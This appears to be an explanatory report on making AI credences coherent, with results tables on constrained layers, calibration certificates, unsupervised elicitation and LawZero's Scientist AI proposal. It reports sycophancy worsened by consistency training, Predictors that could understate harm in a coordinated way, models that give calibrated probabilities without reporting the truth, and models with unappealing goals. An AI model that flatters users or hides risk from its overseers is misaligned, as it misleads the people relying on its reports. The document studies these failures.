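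Making a model's answers agree across wordings can also spread a mistake. Pres and colleagues cite experiments by Africa and Mani (2026) in which training for consistency worsened *sycophancy*, the tendency of a model to shift its answers towards what a user seems to believe. The experiments used models that researchers had set up to study such faults. Consistency training ought to reduce sycophancy, because it penalizes answers that change with the user's opinion, but a model can equally satisfy the penalty by giving the flattering answer every time. Pres and colleagues also warn that a model may learn to avoid contradiction by being overly cautious, or become too rigid for tasks where the context should change the answer.

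When sentences aren't built from templates, someone first has to find out which ones are related. Dragonevskiy tried replacing the fixed bettor with a small network that had to learn where to bet. The network divided a budget among eight bets without being told which four were on related claims and which four were decoys that could never guarantee a profit. The share it put on the genuine bets rose from about 50% to 75%. The model trained against it became about as coherent as the one trained against the fixed bettor, but was less accurate on chains of comparisons, at 74%. The network used clues such as negation words and overlapping vocabulary, which are reliable in templated sentences. Dragonevskiy hasn't yet tested the method on ordinary text, where two sentences can share most of their words and be unrelated, or share none and mean the same thing.

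## Which route does better when the two are compared directly?

Few experiments have compared built-in or corrected coherence with trained coherence on the same task. When the rules are strict and can all be written down, enforcing them while the system answers has clearly outperformed training alone. Results for probabilities are mixed, and in one family of models, removing a guarantee of coherence improved the forecasts.

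### Strict rules

In the best-known comparison, from 2022, Ahmed and colleagues tested their constrained layer against the semantic loss, the training penalty for breaking logical rules. Both methods used the same kind of underlying network. The three tasks were to find the shortest path between two points on a small grid with some links missing, to predict how a person would rank four kinds of sushi given their ranking of six others, and to find the easiest route across a map from the video game Warcraft II. An output is valid if it obeys the rules of the task, so a route with a gap is invalid.

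| Task | Plain network | Semantic loss | Constrained layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path on a small grid | 5.6% correct, 7.0% valid | 28.5% correct, 75.2% valid | 37.6% correct, 100% valid |
| Sushi ranking | 1.0% correct, 2.7% valid | 15.0% correct, 69.8% valid | 20.8% correct, 100% valid |
| Warcraft route | 55.0% correct, 56.9% valid | 59.4% correct, 61.2% valid | 78.2% correct, 100% valid |

On the grid, 38% of the valid paths produced with the semantic loss were correct, compared with 37.6% for the layer. For sushi, about 21% of valid outputs were correct with either method. So the layer's advantage on these two tasks is about what would result from replacing each invalid output with a valid one of average quality. On the Warcraft maps, 97% of the valid routes produced with the semantic loss were optimal, so nearly all the errors with that method were invalid routes.

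Which method does better depends on how they are scored. If we count individual map squares instead of whole routes, the plain network got about 97.7% of them right and the constrained layer about 96.3%. By this measure, a route with one missing square is nearly perfect, though a traveller couldn't use it, while a good alternative route may score poorly because it differs from the best one in many squares.

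This comparison also changed two things at once. The layer enforced the rules, but it could also represent correlations between labels, which the semantic loss ignores. Konathala, Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2026), in *CASPER*, came closer to isolating the effect of enforcement. Their layer goes through the labels in order, works out which values the earlier choices still allow, and picks the most probable of those. They tried it on Warcraft maps of two sizes, using it in training, when answering, or both:

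| Version | Cheapest route, 12×12 map | Valid route, 12×12 map | Cheapest route, 30×30 map | Valid route, 30×30 map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 59.7% | 62.5% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Layer in training only | 57.8% | 60.5% | 5.7% | 9.4% |
| Layer when answering only | 78.3% | 100% | 11.5% | 100% |
| Layer in both | 78.7% | 100% | 12.1% | 100% |

Almost all of the benefit came from using the layer when answering. Adding it to a network that had never trained with it worked nearly as well as using it throughout. When the layer was removed after training, the network broke the rules about as often as before. This isn't quite a fair test of learned enforcement, because a network that trains with the layer can rely on it to fix mistakes. But the training also penalized large corrections by the layer, which somewhat encouraged outputs that needed less correction. Three other methods, which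 bring the rules into training through approximations, produced valid routes on at most 68% of the small maps. On the large maps, two of them produced valid routes about 6% of the time, and the third was too slow to finish.

The guarantee can require a lot of computation. Ahmed and colleagues' layer handled the 12×12 maps in 2022, but in the 2026 tests it exceeded a limit of five seconds per training example. Konathala and colleagues wrote the path rule differently, as a walk that may revisit squares, and the amount of computation such a layer needs depends on how its rules are written. Their own layer needs a preparatory step whose computation can grow exponentially with the number of labels the rules link.

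Konathala and colleagues also used their layer with a language model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which they fine-tuned to complete sudoku boards. With the layer, the model completed 65.3% of boards correctly, against 25.4% with CTSketch, one of the approximate methods. The full system then blanked out doubtful squares and passed the board to a conventional solver. This raised the scores to 81.8% and 80.0%, reducing the layer's lead from 39.9 percentage points to 1.8.

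These results are about consistent choices, which is a weaker property than coherent credences. In Konathala and colleagues' worked example, a network gives a shape a 0.3 chance of being yellow and gives two other colours 0.5 and 0.2, but a rule requires the shape to be yellow. Coherent credences would be 1, 0 and 0, but their layer returns 0.405, 0.395 and 0.2, just enough to make yellow the top choice. Ahmed and colleagues' layer makes the credences coherent, but their tests scored only its single best output.

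The tasks also favour enforcement because all the rules were known beforehand and one broken rule made an output worthless. Neither is usually true of forecasting, where a set of slightly incoherent credences can still be very useful. Even with strict rules, guaranteeing valid outputs doesn't ensure the best accuracy. In a test of adding two 100-digit numbers from images of handwritten digits, Konathala and colleagues' layer got 13.8% of the sums right. DeepSoftLog got 28.0% without that guarantee, because its design included the schoolbook procedure of carrying digits.

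### Better forecasts without the guarantee

Conditional neural processes, which predict values at new points, keep their marginals consistent by assuming the points are independent, though they often aren't. In *Autoregressive Conditional Neural Processes*, Bruinsma, Markou and colleagues (2023) found that the same trained networks did much better when used in a way that gives up this consistency.

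Their method forecasts one place at a time. It draws a value from the forecast for one place, adds it to the known data as if someone had observed it, and then forecasts the next place. Suppose a cold front will bring frost to both Oslo and Bergen or to neither, with equal probability. Independent forecasts of 0.5 for each city give "frost in both" and "frost in neither" a probability of only 0.25 each. Suppose instead that the network forecasts Oslo first, again at 0.5, and then gives Bergen a 0.9 probability of frost if Oslo had frost and 0.3 if it didn't. "Frost in both" then gets 0.45 and "frost in neither" gets 0.35, so this forecast gives a higher probability to whichever outcome happens.

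But these answers imply a probability of 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6 for frost in Bergen, while the network would give 0.5 if asked about Bergen alone. The forecast for one city depends on which other cities the user asked about and in what order.

Bruinsma and colleagues measured the average log-probability that each method gave to the true values, so higher scores are better. They also tested Gaussian neural processes, which keep consistent marginals and allow correlations but can only produce bell-shaped forecasts:

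| Data | Independent forecasts | One place at a time | Best Gaussian neural process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial sawtooth curves | 2.38 | 3.60 | 2.62 |
| Brain recordings, filling in part of a channel | −2.07 | −0.63 | −0.57 |
| Simulated cloud cover over Antarctica | 0.58 | 0.88 | 0.60 |

The new method left the average error in predicted cloud cover unchanged at 13.01 percentage points. Forecasts for individual places were no more accurate, so the gain came from how well the forecasts for different places fitted together. This matters to someone who needs the probability of a combination of conditions, such as low wind at a wind farm and thick cloud over a solar farm on the same day.

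The consistent Gaussian models were held back by the few kinds of distribution they could represent, not by coherence itself, since the true probabilities are coherent. A third type, which keeps consistent marginals without being limited to Gaussian distributions, scored 3.51 on the sawtooth curves, nearly as high as the inconsistent method. But it is harder to train, and it did much worse on the brain recordings. Giving up consistency was an easier way to represent complicated distributions. *Convolutional Conditional Neural Processes* (2024) similarly argues that giving up consistency lets neural processes avoid the often intractable computation required to condition with Bayes' rule.

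This method reduces the work of training but adds work when the model is used, because the network has to run once per place instead of once in total. Choices that shouldn't matter, such as how closely the places are spaced, can also affect the forecasts.

Designers can also add structure that has drawbacks and still doesn't produce the property they wanted. In *Architectural and Inferential Inductive Biases For Exchangeable Sequence Modeling*, Mittal, Li and colleagues (2025) studied transformers, the type of network behind language models, on data whose order carries no information. Tosses of a coin with an unknown bias are an example, since heads-then-tails and tails-then-heads should be equally probable. Several designs restrict which data each part of the network can use, so that the network's next prediction doesn't depend on the order of earlier data.

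Mittal and colleagues prove that this doesn't make the probability of a whole sequence independent of its order. The earlier coin-tossing model gives heads a probability of 0.6 on the first toss, then 0.8 after heads and 0.5 after tails. It meets the designers' condition, because after a single toss there is no order to ignore. Yet it gives heads-then-tails a probability of 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 and tails-then-heads 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20. In tests on synthetic data, the special designs needed more computation than an ordinary transformer and predicted less well.

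### A correction step against training

*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* comes closest to a direct comparison for a language model's credences. Besides training a small model against a bettor, Dragonevskiy corrected the original model's answers without any training. He took 206 pairs of claims, each either a claim and its negation or two paraphrases of the same claim, and moved the credences in each pair to the nearest coherent values. The share of credences on the correct side of 0.5 rose from 0.527 to 0.612 for negation pairs but fell from 0.500 to 0.468 for paraphrase pairs.

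The model trained against the bettor did far better on new facts than the corrected model, at about 85%, but the control model trained on facts alone did nearly as well. Most of the lead over the corrected model therefore came from learning facts, not from coherence. A fairer test would also have corrected the control model's answers and compared them with those of the model trained against the bettor.

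The fall on paraphrase pairs is consistent with the accuracy theorem, under which projection improves the total Brier score in every world, because the share of credences on the correct side of 0.5 is a different measure. Suppose a model gives a true claim a credence of 0.55 and a paraphrase of it 0.35. Projection moves both to 0.45. The total Brier score improves from 0.625 to 0.605, but the number of credences on the correct side falls from one to none. If the claim were false, the Brier score would improve by the same amount and the number would rise from one to two.

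When the credences for two paraphrases fall on opposite sides of 0.5, projection moves both to the side of the more extreme one. This raises the share of correct answers only if the more extreme credence is usually right. There was little reason to expect it to be, because the original model did no better than chance on these pairs. With so few pairs, the fall of three percentage points may also be due to chance.

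A tendency to answer "yes" could explain why negation pairs did better. Suppose the model gives a true claim 0.8 and its negation 0.6. Projection lowers both by 0.2, to 0.6 and 0.4, so both are then on the correct side of 0.5. Requiring the two credences to sum to 1 cancels the tendency because it had raised both. If the tendency raises the credences in two paraphrases, averaging them does not remove it.

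Dragonevskiy's correction minimizes the largest change to any one credence, whereas the projection in the theorem minimizes straight-line distance. The two methods give the same result for a single pair, so this difference doesn't explain the fall, but it matters for larger groups. Suppose a reasoner gives 0.7 to rain, 0.5 to no rain, and 0.5 to some unrelated claim. Making the rain forecasts coherent requires changing at least one of them by 0.1 or more, so a method that looks only at the largest change could also move the unrelated claim to 0.4. If that claim turned out true, its Brier score would worsen by 0.11, far more than the improvement of 0.02 on the rain forecasts. A developer who wants the theorem's guarantee should therefore use straight-line distance.

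### What more data and computing power might change

None of these experiments shows whether training would catch up at a much larger scale. The closest well-studied parallel is symmetry in physical problems. If someone rotates a scene of colliding objects, the correct prediction rotates with it. A designer can build this symmetry into a network, which is then called *equivariant*. The alternative is *data augmentation*, which trains an ordinary network on randomly rotated, shifted and mirrored copies of the data.

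Coherence similarly requires that rewording a claim leave its credence unchanged and that negating it turn a credence of p into 1 − p. Pres and colleagues describe consistency training as a third way to impose such structure, alongside architecture and augmentation.

Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024), in *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, compared an ordinary transformer with an equivariant one. Both networks had to predict where several rigid objects would be at the next moment, given their shapes at two earlier moments. With little data, the equivariant network did much better, but the ordinary network closed the gap when it was trained with data augmentation for thousands of passes through the data.

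More computing power, by contrast, did not clearly narrow the gap. When data were practically unlimited, so that each network trained on each example only once, augmentation made no difference, and the equivariant network's error was about half that of the ordinary network at every training budget from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ operations. The curves that Brehmer and colleagues fitted imply that the ordinary network's error was 2.3 times the equivariant network's at the smallest budget and 1.8 times at the largest. The gap may be closing slowly, but the fits are uncertain enough that it could equally be constant or growing.

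The experiment covered one task and two types of network, and its largest training run used about a millionth of the compute used for the largest language models at the time. Counting operations may also make the equivariant network look better than it is. Two networks with the same count could differ by a factor of ten in training time, and the equivariant one ran less efficiently on standard hardware. Brehmer and colleagues also note that the developers of AlphaFold 3, a leading model of protein structure, found no benefit from an equivariant design and used augmentation instead.

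The comparison with rotations suggests that built-in structure can remain useful for coherence even when data are plentiful, and that training can make up for its absence if the training data cover the relevant relations thoroughly. Such coverage is much easier to achieve for rotations, because a program can rotate any scene and the rotated copy is always a correct example. A program can also negate a simple claim, and Dragonevskiy's Brier penalty on claims and their negations, which works like augmentation, roughly halved the guaranteed profit on negations. But nobody can list all the relations among possible questions, whether for training or for a built-in structure, so the comparison is a better guide to negations and rewordings than to coherence in general.

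### The routes side by side

The main methods differ in what they guarantee and in where they tend to fail:

| Route | Guarantee | Coverage | Cost when answering | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One joint distribution for all answers | Full coherence among the events it contains | Only events the designer or the data supplied | Low for a compact circuit, but can grow exponentially | It has no answer to a new question, or someone matches a question to the wrong event |
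| Constrained output layer | Coherent credences, or only consistent top choices, for one input | A fixed list of labels and rules | Extra computation that grows with the complexity of the rules | A reworded input gets different answers |
| Language model that writes a formal model | Coherence within that formal model, if all answers use the same calculation | Almost anything the language model can formalize | Writing the model and often running many simulations | The formal model is wrong, or differs between sessions |
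| Correction step | Coherence among the collected answers, if the correction is exact | Any questions whose relations someone can state | Several answers per question, then a calculation | A good answer moves towards a bad one |
| Training on outcomes alone | None | Potentially any question | Nothing extra | Incoherence remains where data are scarce or uneven |
| Training with a coherence penalty | None | The trained relations, with some carry-over to others | Nothing extra | Answers become coherent but uninformative |

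## Does coherence make a system more accurate or safer?

Even a perfect method of enforcing coherence would leave most errors in place. Suppose the true chances in the election example are 0.2 for A, 0.6 for B and 0.8 for "A or B". The agent's credences of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.6 then have a total squared error of 0.22, so their total Brier score will be 0.22 worse, on average, than that of the true chances. By Pythagoras's theorem, this error is the sum of the squared distance from the agent's credences to the nearest coherent ones (0.433, 0.233 and 0.667), which is 0.013, and the squared distance from those to the true chances, which is 0.207. A coherence check can detect only the first part, and correcting it leaves 94% of the error.

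Coherence can still be a sign of accuracy in a comparison of several models. If the models differ mainly in how much random noise their answers contain, the detectable and undetectable parts of the error grow together. With equal, independent noise in the three answers, about a third of the expected squared error shows up as incoherence, because one direction out of three is perpendicular to the plane of coherent credences. This may be why the more coherent of the 15 models that Andrews and Sarkar tested also tended to be more accurate. But the correlation could disappear once developers train for coherence, since training can shrink the detectable part of the error and leave the rest, as it did in Dragonevskiy's collapsed runs. Coherent models can also share a mistake that they learned from the same sources.

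### What a check without outcomes can prove

Distance from coherence does not measure calibration error. In the earlier example of a town where it rains on half of all days, one forecaster foresees rain perfectly but always answers 0.5 to "Will it stay dry?" This forecaster is calibrated, but its answers would have to change by 0.25 on average to become coherent. Another forecaster always answers 0.9 to rain and 0.1 to dry. Its answers are coherent, but each is 0.4 away from the actual frequency of 0.5.

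Kato asks how much calibration error an auditor can prove from the answers alone. A *certificate* is a lower bound on the error that holds whatever the outcomes were. Suppose a forecaster's answers follow four patterns, each on a quarter of all days:

| Pattern | "Will it rain?" | "Will it stay dry?" | Average change needed for coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
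| 3 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.125 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.125 |

The answers to each question average 0.5, so the averages are coherent and show no error. The average change needed is 0.1875, but the provable calibration error is only a third of that, 0.0625. The error is that low if it rains exactly when the first answer is 1. The answers to the first question are then calibrated, and so are the answers of 0.5 to the second, because half of those days stay dry. The only errors are the answers of 0.75 on days that always stay dry and 0.25 on days that never do. Each is off by 0.25, and together they make up a quarter of all the answers, so the average error is 0.0625.

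To prove that no other weather could make the error smaller, Kato uses a bettor whose stake on each question may depend only on the answer to that question. Under pattern 3, the bettor buys both tickets for a total of 0.75 and collects 1. Under pattern 4, the bettor sells both for 1.25 and pays out 1. The bettor would also like to buy the "dry" ticket under pattern 1 and sell it under pattern 2, but its price is 0.5 in both cases, so the stake must be the same. With half a ticket on each question, the guaranteed profit averages 0.0625 a day. Kato proves that the best guaranteed profit equals the smallest calibration error compatible with the answers, provided the answers take finitely many values.

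Small changes in the answers can change this exact bound a lot. If the forecaster who foresees rain perfectly changes its answer of 0.5 to 0.499 before dry days and 0.501 before wet ones, the provable error jumps from 0 to just over 0.25, because that answer now distinguishes the two kinds of day. Rounding to two decimals brings the bound back to 0. Kato therefore also limits how quickly the bettor's stakes can change with the answers. This gives a smaller but more stable bound, which is still positive whenever the exact one is.

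A positive certificate proves that the answer to at least one of the questions has an error that large, but not which one. A certificate of zero doesn't rule out errors, since a forecaster who always answers 0.9 and 0.1 would also get one.

In a test with methods fixed in advance, Kato put questions about news stories and encyclopedia entries to four systems, including Jev and a small Qwen model. The certificates were positive for all seven combinations of system and dataset, ranging from 0.029 to 0.194. Kato had dropped an eighth combination after a pilot. The certificates were between about half and nine tenths of the calibration error that Kato estimated from the true labels, so they detected much of the error without using labels. A simpler check, which in effect tests only whether the average answers are coherent, did slightly better in five of the seven cases, so the extra mathematics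 added little in practice for these systems.

### Can coherence reveal what a model takes to be true?

A language model may represent facts internally that its answers don't reflect. Researchers have tried to find those representations using logical consistency, since a claim and its negation can't both be true. Collin Burns and colleagues introduced the best-known method, *contrast-consistent search*, in 2022. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. A program gives the model each claim twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and records the network's activations, the numbers it computes internally. The program subtracts each group's average from the activations in that group, so that the difference between the words "Yes" and "No" doesn't dominate. It then looks for a weighted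 sum of the activations that gives the two versions of each claim scores that add up to 1. It also rewards confident scores, because otherwise it could meet that condition by scoring everything 0.5.

On ten varied datasets, the method did better than simply asking the model. But in 2023, Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues showed that many features besides truth satisfy the same conditions. For example, if the prompt mentions a character's opinion, that character agrees with exactly one version of each claim, so the method can pick out that agreement instead of truth.

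Any method that relies on consistency alone has this problem. For 100 unrelated claims and their negations, there are 2¹⁰⁰ ways to mark one of each pair as true, and all of them are consistent and confident. Each is a corner of the coherent set, and consistency gives no reason to prefer one corner to another, or even to decide which end of the method's scale means "true".

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) added another criterion, *mutual predictability*. Its method, *internal coherence maximization*, searches for a set of true-or-false labels that the model can easily predict from one another. To score a set, the program hides each label in turn, shows the model the other labelled examples, and records the probability the model gives to the hidden label. The score is a weight times the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities, minus the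 number of logical contradictions, such as two different answers to the same mathematics problem both being labelled true.

Trying every possible set of labels would take far too long. The program starts with about eight examples labelled at random and then adds or revises one label at a time, repairing any contradictions this creates. It keeps changes that improve the score and occasionally keeps one that doesn't, which helps it to escape from a poor starting point. Finally, the researchers fine-tune the model on the labels it has produced. They compared the results with those of contrast-consistent search and of training on labels from outside:

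| Task | Contrast-consistent search | Internal coherence maximization | Training on outside labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging mathematical solutions | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% (correct labels) |
| Judging answers about common misconceptions | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% (correct labels) |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.5% (crowd workers' labels) |

The models were Llama 3.1 8B for the mathematics and Llama 3.1 70B for the other two tasks. The method can also bring out abilities that exceed people's. It reached about 80% accuracy at guessing which of two blog posts a man had written, compared with 60% for human judges.

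Logical consistency explains only part of the method's success. When Wen and colleagues removed it, the best results were often about as good, but the search was more likely to end up giving every example the same label. On the third task, this nearly always happened. Consistency mainly rules out trivial solutions like this one. Mutual predictability selects the concept, which has to be one the model already connects with the task. When the researchers defined the better poem in each pair as the one that mentioned the sun, the method did no better than guessing.

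A later theoretical paper, *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026), supports this reading. It treats internal coherence maximization as a search for the answers that are jointly most probable under the pretrained model, and shows that this search improves accuracy when the model's probabilities already approximate the data-generating process well. Coherence in this sense is more demanding than consistency with at least one probability distribution, because it favours one particular distribution.

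Canavan and colleagues tested methods under less favourable conditions. Instead of internal coherence maximization, they used a method that takes less compute and repeatedly relabels examples using the model's previous labels. An earlier comparison had found the two about equally accurate. The team also tested contrast-consistent search and several other methods.

In one test, each mathematics problem included a remark that a character agreed with one of two solutions, chosen at random. Most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy. Adding stray punctuation to the chosen solution usually changed accuracy by less than five points. In another test, the question was whether politicians' statements and similar claims were factually correct, but most methods sorted them by political leaning. The methods seem to find whichever feature is most prominent to the model, even when the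 prompt specifies a different one.

The methods also produced overconfident predictions. On a mixture of mathematical solutions and political value judgments, such as liberal or conservative statements about how society should work, their predictions were about as confident for the value judgments as for the mathematics. In a real application, nobody would have the correct labels, so such failures could go unnoticed. Coherence can help extract what a model knows, but someone still has to check that the extracted feature represents truth rather than a character's opinion.

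### Coherence in the Scientist AI proposal

The same distinction between truth and what people say is central to Scientist AI, LawZero's design for a system that predicts without pursuing goals. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed it in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). The system's *world model* generates theories about what causes what, and gives more weight to those that fit the data well and have short descriptions. Its *inference machine*, a neural network, answers questions by approximating the weighted average of the theories' predictions.

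The proposal's safety case depends mainly on the system having no goals of its own, but this averaging is meant to add protection against overconfidence. Suppose two theories explain the data equally well, and one gives a proposed action a 0.4 probability of causing serious harm while the other gives it 0. The average is 0.2, which would be high enough for a cautious safety filter to block the action. A system trained in the ordinary way might settle on either theory, so it could assign the action no risk at all.

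This caution comes from weighting the theories by the evidence. Coherence alone doesn't require it, because a system that put all its weight on the harmless theory would also be coherent. Coherence adds a narrower protection, since nobody can get a different estimate of the risk by splitting up the question differently.

The 2025 proposal also warns that well-calibrated probabilities don't prevent deception. A model could give excellent probabilities for what people will write, including their lies and mistakes, without reporting what is true. In response, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes labeling each item in the training data either as an established fact, such as a direct measurement or a proof, or as a record that someone said something. The system would also estimate whether each recorded claim is true, treating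 its truth as a hidden fact that could help explain why people made it.

The 2026 design specifies some parts of the system's coherence and leaves others to training:

| Part | Specified or learned? |
|---|---|
| Target probabilities | Specified as one Bayesian distribution conditioned on the data, and so coherent by definition |
| Separation of facts from claims | Specified as a requirement, without a finished method |
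| Predictor's answers | Learned by a network that approximates the target |
| Hidden explanations considered for each question | Proposed by a second learned component, the Explainer |
| Rule for withholding risky answers | Specified in ordinary code, but it uses the Predictor's learned estimates of harm |

So the system isn't coherent by construction, even though its target is. Bengio and colleagues accept that in practice the Predictor "will never exactly represent a consistent probability distribution", so its direct answers may be incoherent. Averaging over the Explainer's proposals should help, but the Predictor also supplies the probabilities that go into the average. The accuracy argument assumes that the answers converge on the target as training continues.

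Bengio and colleagues base their safety argument on a different property, which is that training never rewards the Predictor for what happens after someone uses its answers. Training therefore doesn't directly encourage it to steer events. To cause serious harm, a Predictor would have to understate the risk on many questions in a coordinated way. Bengio and colleagues group all possible Predictors by their training loss. Let R be the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training, and let C be the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. The probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor is then at most C × R.

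The theorem is simple algebra, so its usefulness depends on whether C and R are small, and nobody can calculate either one in practice. The paper suggests that R is tiny, using an example in which the Predictor guards a mental-health chatbot. Seriously harming 100 users might require the Predictor to miss the danger in 100 messages to each user, or 10,000 messages in total. If 1% of Predictors made any particular mistake, and the mistakes were independent, only one Predictor in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰ would make all 10,000.

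Bengio and colleagues give this only as an illustration and don't assume independence in the theorem. But a neural network's mistakes could be far from independent. A single false belief, such as that flattery never harms anyone, might cause all 10,000 at once, and the share of dangerous Predictors could then be close to 1%. Such a Predictor could be entirely coherent, and then consistency checks wouldn't reveal the problem. The training objective would penalize the false belief if the data contradicted it, but that would be a penalty for inaccuracy, not incoherence.

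Even accurate estimates of harm might not be enough to keep a system safe, because the rule for withholding answers applies to one answer at a time. Many answers that each add an acceptable risk could together create an unacceptable one. Bengio and colleagues therefore treat the safety of the whole sequence of answers as a separate condition that developers must check.

LawZero's announcement, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), limits its argument to the risk that the Predictor develops hidden goals. It excludes deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes and larger agents that use the Predictor as a component. The work presents a mathematical framework and proposes experiments, but it doesn't test a finished system. In one of the experiments, researchers would search for dangerous Predictors among those with similar training losses. Finding many would refute the claim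 that dangerous Predictors are rare, though the claim could still be false if the search found none.

### Coherence is neutral about aims

Someone could turn even a purely predictive system into an agent by repeatedly asking it what a person with a certain goal would do next and then carrying out the answers. This risk is acknowledged in the 2025 proposal. More coherent predictions would help such an agent pursue harmful goals, such as spreading a disease, as well as beneficial ones.

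Preferences can also be coherent without being good. Andrews describes a test from economics in which a model repeatedly chooses what to buy, each time with a different budget and prices. The model passes if a single ranking of the goods could explain all its choices. A model that always spent its whole budget on lottery tickets would pass, even if it needed food.

According to Andrews, GPT-3.5, an early chatbot, averaged above 0.997 on this kind of test in a 2023 study and did better than people in comparable experiments. A score of 1 means no detectable inconsistency, and 0.997 means roughly that treating each budget as 0.3% smaller would remove every contradiction. The test was fairly easy because it used only two goods and a limited number of budgets. Another study found that telling models to act as specialists, such as an economist or a biotechnology expert, made their choices much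 less consistent.

Andrews also reports that in 2025 Mantas Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models mostly satisfied the axioms of expected utility but sometimes had unappealing goals. Greater coherence evidently didn't remove those goals. In 2026, however, Tak and colleagues tested language models on von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms and found widespread violations, although models that reasoned more before answering complied substantially better.

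How coherence affects an advanced agent's safety depends on the agent's goals. An agent with coherent preferences is less likely to undo its own work, so it is more useful if its goals are good and more dangerous if they are bad. But coherent preferences are easier to study, because an evaluator can work out a model's preference ranking from some of its choices and use it to predict others. An incoherent model's good behaviour in one set of tests is weaker evidence of how it will behave in the next.
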